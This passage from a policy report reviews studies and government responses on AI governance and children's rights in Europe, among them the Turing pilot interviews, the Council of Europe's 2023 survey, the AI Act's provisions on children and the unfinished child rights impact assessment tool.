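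| Consultation | About half had direct input from children | Guideline writers rarely consulted children or families |

The Turing report and the Oxford review differ most on consultation, probably because they cover different documents. The Turing team mainly selected texts about children, while the Oxford review also included general AI guidelines. Wang and colleagues observe that replacing "children" with "socially vulnerable groups" in many of these guidelines would hardly change their meaning. The Oxford review's agreement with the Turing report is useful support but not fully independent, since both rely on the UNICEF guidance and General comment No. 25.

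The Oxford review also covers two subjects that had no code in the Turing study. One is the role of parents, who make many decisions on a child's behalf. Wang and colleagues found little guidance on how parents and children should decide together, and they criticise UNICEF and others for assuming that parents know more about technology. They argue that children use AI with almost instinctive ease. The UK survey gives some reason to doubt this, since 55% of the children had never heard the term "generative AI", and 68% of those who had said an adult had talked to them about AI. Children can use a chatbot easily without knowing the term, but their parents' explanations still seem to matter.

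The other subject is testing. In an earlier survey of 188 AI systems for children, the Oxford team had found that almost all the developers relied solely on technical measures such as accuracy. A filter could correctly identify 95% of inappropriate images and still block sex education or make a teenager feel watched. Wang and colleagues want children, parents and teachers to help decide what a good system would do. They also recommend involving developers in writing the principles, building legal and professional accountability around children, and working more closely across disciplines. Involving developers fills a gap in the Turing recommendations, because someone has to turn a principle such as "best interests" into a design decision. But Wang and colleagues, too, do not propose a particular legal duty or a body to enforce it.

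## What public officials and governments said about national rules

Most legal duties, and the bodies that enforce them, have to come from national governments. Members of the Turing team asked officials about national practice in the UK in 2021 and across Europe in 2023.

### The 2021 pilot in the UK

UNICEF asked organisations around the world to try out its draft guidance on AI for children. In *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?*, Briggs, Aitken and Leslie describe how the Turing Institute contributed by holding 14 interviews with UK public sector organisations between June and August 2021. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the organisations worked in fields such as health, education and regulation. The team concentrated on three of the draft's nine requirements: teaching governments and businesses about AI and children's rights, including children, and preparing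 children for developments in AI.

The interviewees were keen to involve children but saw many difficulties. They did not know which of the many guidance documents to use, and wanted the documents to work together. They asked UNICEF for more practical guidance, with recommendations for each sector. They also thought the public knew little about data.

Briggs and colleagues report that officials were also generally unclear about how to apply the principles of a binding law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main law on personal data and whose rules the UK kept after leaving the EU. Turning voluntary guidance into law would therefore not necessarily have made it easier to follow.

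Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these problems were. The interviewers also had a stake in the answers, because they had helped to produce the UNICEF guidance and were preparing their own workbook on children's data. The workbook may have met the request for practical help, but it also added to the number of documents officials had to consider.

### The Council of Europe survey

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In April 2022, at a conference in Rome to launch its children's rights strategy, it identified a lack of legal frameworks on AI and children's rights as a key challenge. Its Steering Committee for the Rights of the Child then worked with the Turing Institute to find out what national law existed. *Mapping Study on the rights of the child and artificial intelligence* (Aitken, Mahomed and colleagues, 2024) reports the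 results. Its four named authors had all worked on the Turing report.

The committee's secretariat sent member states an online survey of 53 questions in July 2023, with a deadline of 13 October. An opening question directed each government to different parts of the survey, depending on whether it had a law, only guidance or neither. Sixteen states replied. The UK sent some general information but did not complete the survey.

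| What the government reported | States |
|---|---|
| A national law on AI and children's rights | Portugal |
| No such law, but recommended guidance | Armenia, Belgium, Finland, Switzerland, Türkiye |
| Neither | Albania, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Slovenia |
| Not assigned to any of these groups in the study | Hungary, Latvia, Norway |

The one positive answer concerned Portugal's Charter on Human Rights in the Digital Era, a general digital rights law that parliament passed in 2021. Article 9 covers AI and robots. Article 20 gives children a right to special protection in cyberspace and to express their opinions, but does not mention AI. The charter does not recommend a child rights impact assessment.

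Some of the other 15 countries still reported relevant laws. Norway said it needed no special legislation because its existing laws apply to any technology. Iceland is in the "neither" group, but it said in the survey that its data protection laws include articles on children's privacy that are relevant to AI. Aitken and colleagues define a legal framework broadly enough to include such laws, but the governments seem to have interpreted the question in different ways.

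### Whether existing law was enough

Governments disagreed about whether the UNCRC alone gives children enough protection in relation to AI. The published percentages correspond to three states that agreed, three that disagreed, three that were undecided, two that gave another answer and five that did not respond. One government argued that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both still unfinished at the time, showed that the UNCRC was not enough. This argument is weak because states often write new laws to carry out a treaty they consider sound. A country that had made the UNCRC part of its national law gave a more useful answer. It considered the treaty a good base, particularly with General comment No. 25, but thought specific legislation on children and AI would still be necessary.

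Opinions on the GDPR were also mixed. Latvia and Iceland stressed how much it covers, including automated decisions. Germany pointed out that the GDPR does not oblige companies to verify a child's age. Germany also doubted that children or parents can give informed consent when they cannot foresee every later use of the data. For example, a father might let a reading app record his daughter's voice without expecting the company to train a speech model on the recordings later.

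Germany, like Switzerland, nonetheless said that a major reason for not drafting a new law was its belief that existing data protection and children's rights laws are sufficient. Germany's two answers are hard to reconcile, although a government may see gaps in a law and still prefer to amend it.

The GDPR also lets countries set different ages at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. The default is 16, and countries may lower it to 13.

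| Age of digital consent | States that reported it |
|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| 15 | Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia |
| 16 | Germany, Hungary |
| 18 | Albania |

A 14-year-old could consent alone in Belgium but would need a parent's consent in Germany. Belgium raised this difference as a concern for services that process data across borders.

### National AI strategies

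Portugal, Norway and Hungary said that their national AI strategies explicitly mention children. The study's country table also lists Germany in this group, but its chart and text do not. Six governments reported that their strategies cover children only implicitly, for instance as a vulnerable group. Iceland was one of the six, although Aitken and colleagues write elsewhere that its strategy does not refer to children even implicitly.

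Finland and France said that their strategies do not mention children. Finland's answer is surprising, given its support for the UNICEF guidance.

### Why governments were waiting

Most of the governments without a law said they had not yet considered the subject in enough depth. Some did not know where to begin or lacked the time and resources, and Iceland added that small countries struggle to keep up with AI. When asked what would make a law difficult to develop, governments most often chose cooperation between agencies and disciplines, and understanding how AI relates to children's rights. They also mentioned budgets, political support and the need to reform other laws.

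Armenia, Latvia, Switzerland and Türkiye said a law could help them implement international standards more effectively. Governments also commonly cited preventing discrimination and better protecting children online as reasons for a law. In Finland, several charities and other non-governmental organisations had already raised the question of a law.

Many governments wanted to see the final AI Act and AI convention before deciding on national rules. Slovenia wanted both in place as a foundation before it developed anything specific to children. Switzerland planned to complete a review of its regulatory options by the end of 2024. Iceland, Norway and Switzerland are outside the EU but indicated that they intended to adopt the AI Act or follow its approach.

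Waiting had practical advantages. A national law might have conflicted with the EU's, and a small ministry could save work by building on a finished text. But waiting left a gap in the rules in the meantime, and it would help children only if the finished texts covered them in some detail.

### How far the answers can be trusted

The 16 states that chose to reply are about a third of the membership. Those missing include Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and the UK, which has a binding Age Appropriate Design Code. The survey therefore cannot show what share of European countries have relevant law, or that Portugal was the only one with such law.

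Some of the percentages also rest on few answers. Aitken and colleagues report that 77% of those who answered one group of questions cited the UNCRC, which matches 10 of 13 states. They take results like this as a sign of considerable awareness, but every member state has ratified the treaty, so citing it in a survey on children's rights does not show that officials apply it to AI.

The governments' admissions are more convincing, because a ministry has little to gain from telling an international committee that it has no law, has not thought about the subject or does not know where to start. The answers are good evidence of how 16 governments explained their inaction in autumn 2023, but not of how well those countries protected children.

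### What the study recommended

Aitken and colleagues made four main recommendations:

- Carry out child rights impact and risk assessments of AI systems. These should examine a system's benefits as well as its risks, assign responsibility for monitoring it, and include a non-technical summary for children.
- Base future national AI laws on children's rights, with clear roles for caregivers, developers and companies.
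- Involve children while drafting those laws and after they take effect.
- Run awareness campaigns and teach children and others about the ethical problems of AI, including profiling and discrimination.

They added that public authorities and companies, not children, are responsible for making online systems safe. They also urged governments to review their laws and urgently reform any that are inadequate. They based this on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life, which requires states to take active steps to protect people as well as avoid interfering with them. This advice is more forceful than any of the Turing report's recommendations because it ties reform to a treaty that already binds all 46 member states.

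The survey supports some of the recommendations better than others. Governments that struggle to understand how AI affects children's rights probably need education. Aitken and colleagues also treat that difficulty as a reason to consult children, although training officials would address it more directly. They say the findings show a "critical need" for impact assessments, but the answers they report contain little about them. The case for assessments comes mainly from General comment No. 25 and the team's earlier work.

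### What the AI Act and the convention say about children

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. That December, the steering committee approved a concept note, the Council of Europe's *Feasibility, timeliness and pertinence of elaborating a Child rights impact assessment tool* (2024), which lists the Act's main references to children. The UNCRC and General comment No. 25 appear in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but impose no duties by themselves. The Act's articles go further:

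| Article of the AI Act | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 5 | Bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age |
| 7 | Treats age as a possible vulnerability when deciding which kinds of system are "high-risk" |
| 9 | Requires risk management for high-risk systems to consider harm to minors |

The note also identifies two gaps. Children's rights are not themselves a criterion for classifying a system as high-risk, a label that can trigger an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Risks to children are also not among the "systemic" risks that bring extra duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. A chatbot that is not high-risk would therefore fall outside Article 9, even if many children used it. The 5Rights Foundation, which wrote the note, had a reason to emphasise these gaps because it was proposing a tool to fill them.

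The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Article 18 requires each party, "in accordance with its domestic law" and its international obligations, to "take due account of any specific needs and vulnerabilities" in relation to the rights of children and people with disabilities. This was little help to governments that had postponed national law until the convention was ready, because the article refers them back to the law they already have. According to the Council of Europe's concept note, the convention also does not require states to apply its obligations to private companies unless they act for the public sector.

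The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that Parliament voted on 11 March 2026, by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining the convention, though joining would not make Article 18 more specific.

### The unfinished impact assessment tool

The concept note proposed a "CRIA+", an impact assessment tool for AI. It would summarise existing principles and set out practical steps for governments and companies at each stage of a system's life, from design to withdrawal. A table or set of case studies would link known risks and possible benefits to specific features of AI systems and to each of the child's rights. The tool would work alone or alongside HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's general method for assessing AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. 5Rights hoped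 other organisations would refer to the tool and stop producing new frameworks, which would have addressed the complaint UK officials made in 2021.

The timetable allowed for a first draft in June 2025, comments from young people that summer and adoption of a final version by the end of the year, but the committee did not keep to it. The Council of Europe's *Twelfth plenary meeting* (2025) records that in November a 5Rights representative presented the main elements of a "possible" tool. The committee told its secretariat to continue the work with the organisation's AI committee.

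The tool was still listed as planned work in April 2026, but the Council of Europe's *Report of the 19th Bureau meeting* (2026) mentions only "a brief update". It was not on the agenda of the full committee's June meeting, where the session on technology dealt with social media and mental health. The Council of Europe's *Thirteenth plenary meeting* (2026) also summarises an evaluation of the organisation's children's rights programme. The evaluator attributed uneven progress to the strategy's growing scope and lack of dedicated resources. These problems may help explain the delay.

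The work also has a new partner, a recently created committee on digital technologies. This committee has taken over the AI committee's guidance on impact assessment, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

The recommendation on education is further along, as the Council of Europe adopted it on 4 September 2026. It advises member states on helping people of all ages, including students, teachers and parents, to understand AI. *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (Cuomo, 2026) reports that it also aims to help them recognise when AI threatens human rights. Like other Council of Europe recommendations, it does not bind governments.

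### UNICEF's warning against waiting

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Motion*, a rapid review by UNICEF and Tech Legality, summarises international and regional AI frameworks and compares how four jurisdictions regulate AI. An ITU document dates the review to December 2025. The two organisations found a variety of approaches and concluded that it was too early to tell which would protect children best. But they advised governments not to "wait and see", because harm to children may be harder to undo than to prevent.

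This advice partly conflicts with what many governments told the Council of Europe in 2023, when they were waiting for particular laws to be finished rather than for long-term evidence. Those laws are now finished, so a government that still has no plan for children can no longer give them as a reason for delay. UNICEF's 2026 brief on AI companions found that few jurisdictions had adopted specific measures for these chatbots.

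### The July 2026 statement

Before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 89 organisations and 38 individuals signed 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, a joint statement calling for new laws. The statement is advocacy, and 5Rights coordinated it, according to the foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children*. The signatories include Save the Children, Amnesty International and the chair of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. Ayça Atabey, a co-author of the Turing report, and Smera Jayadeva, now at the Digital Futures for Children centre at the London School of Economics, signed as individuals.

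The signatories made ten demands. The most ambitious would require companies to show that an AI system affecting children is safe and respects children's rights before they put it on the market. The signatories also want to ban chatbots that imitate people unless companies can show that the chatbots meet the same conditions. Requiring such proof goes well beyond the AI Act provisions in the concept note, and someone would have to decide what counts as adequate.

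The statement describes children as "largely absent from national AI strategies and governance frameworks". For this it cites only UNICEF's *National AI strategies and children* (2020), a policy brief that was almost six years old by then. Penagos (2020), in *What do national AI strategies say about children?*, gives more detail on the review behind the brief, which was the start of UNICEF's work on AI, though she counts 20 strategies and the brief counts 19. Most of the strategies mentioned children only in passing, one had no meaningful mention of them, and barely a handful devoted more than 1,000 words to the subjects reviewed.

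That evidence supports "neglected" better than "absent", and it doesn't cover strategies published since. The Council of Europe survey is more recent and had a similar result, with only three or four of 16 governments reporting an explicit mention of children. But it covers only Europe, and governments answered it in 2023.

The signatories also argue that governments know what to do and now need only the political will. But officials in the two Turing studies said that in 2021 they could not tell which guidance to follow, and that in 2023 many governments had barely considered the subject or found it hard to understand. With political will, a government might spend time and money on the problem, but its officials would still need to know which systems to assess and how to judge the results. The Council of Europe's tool was meant to provide that practical help.
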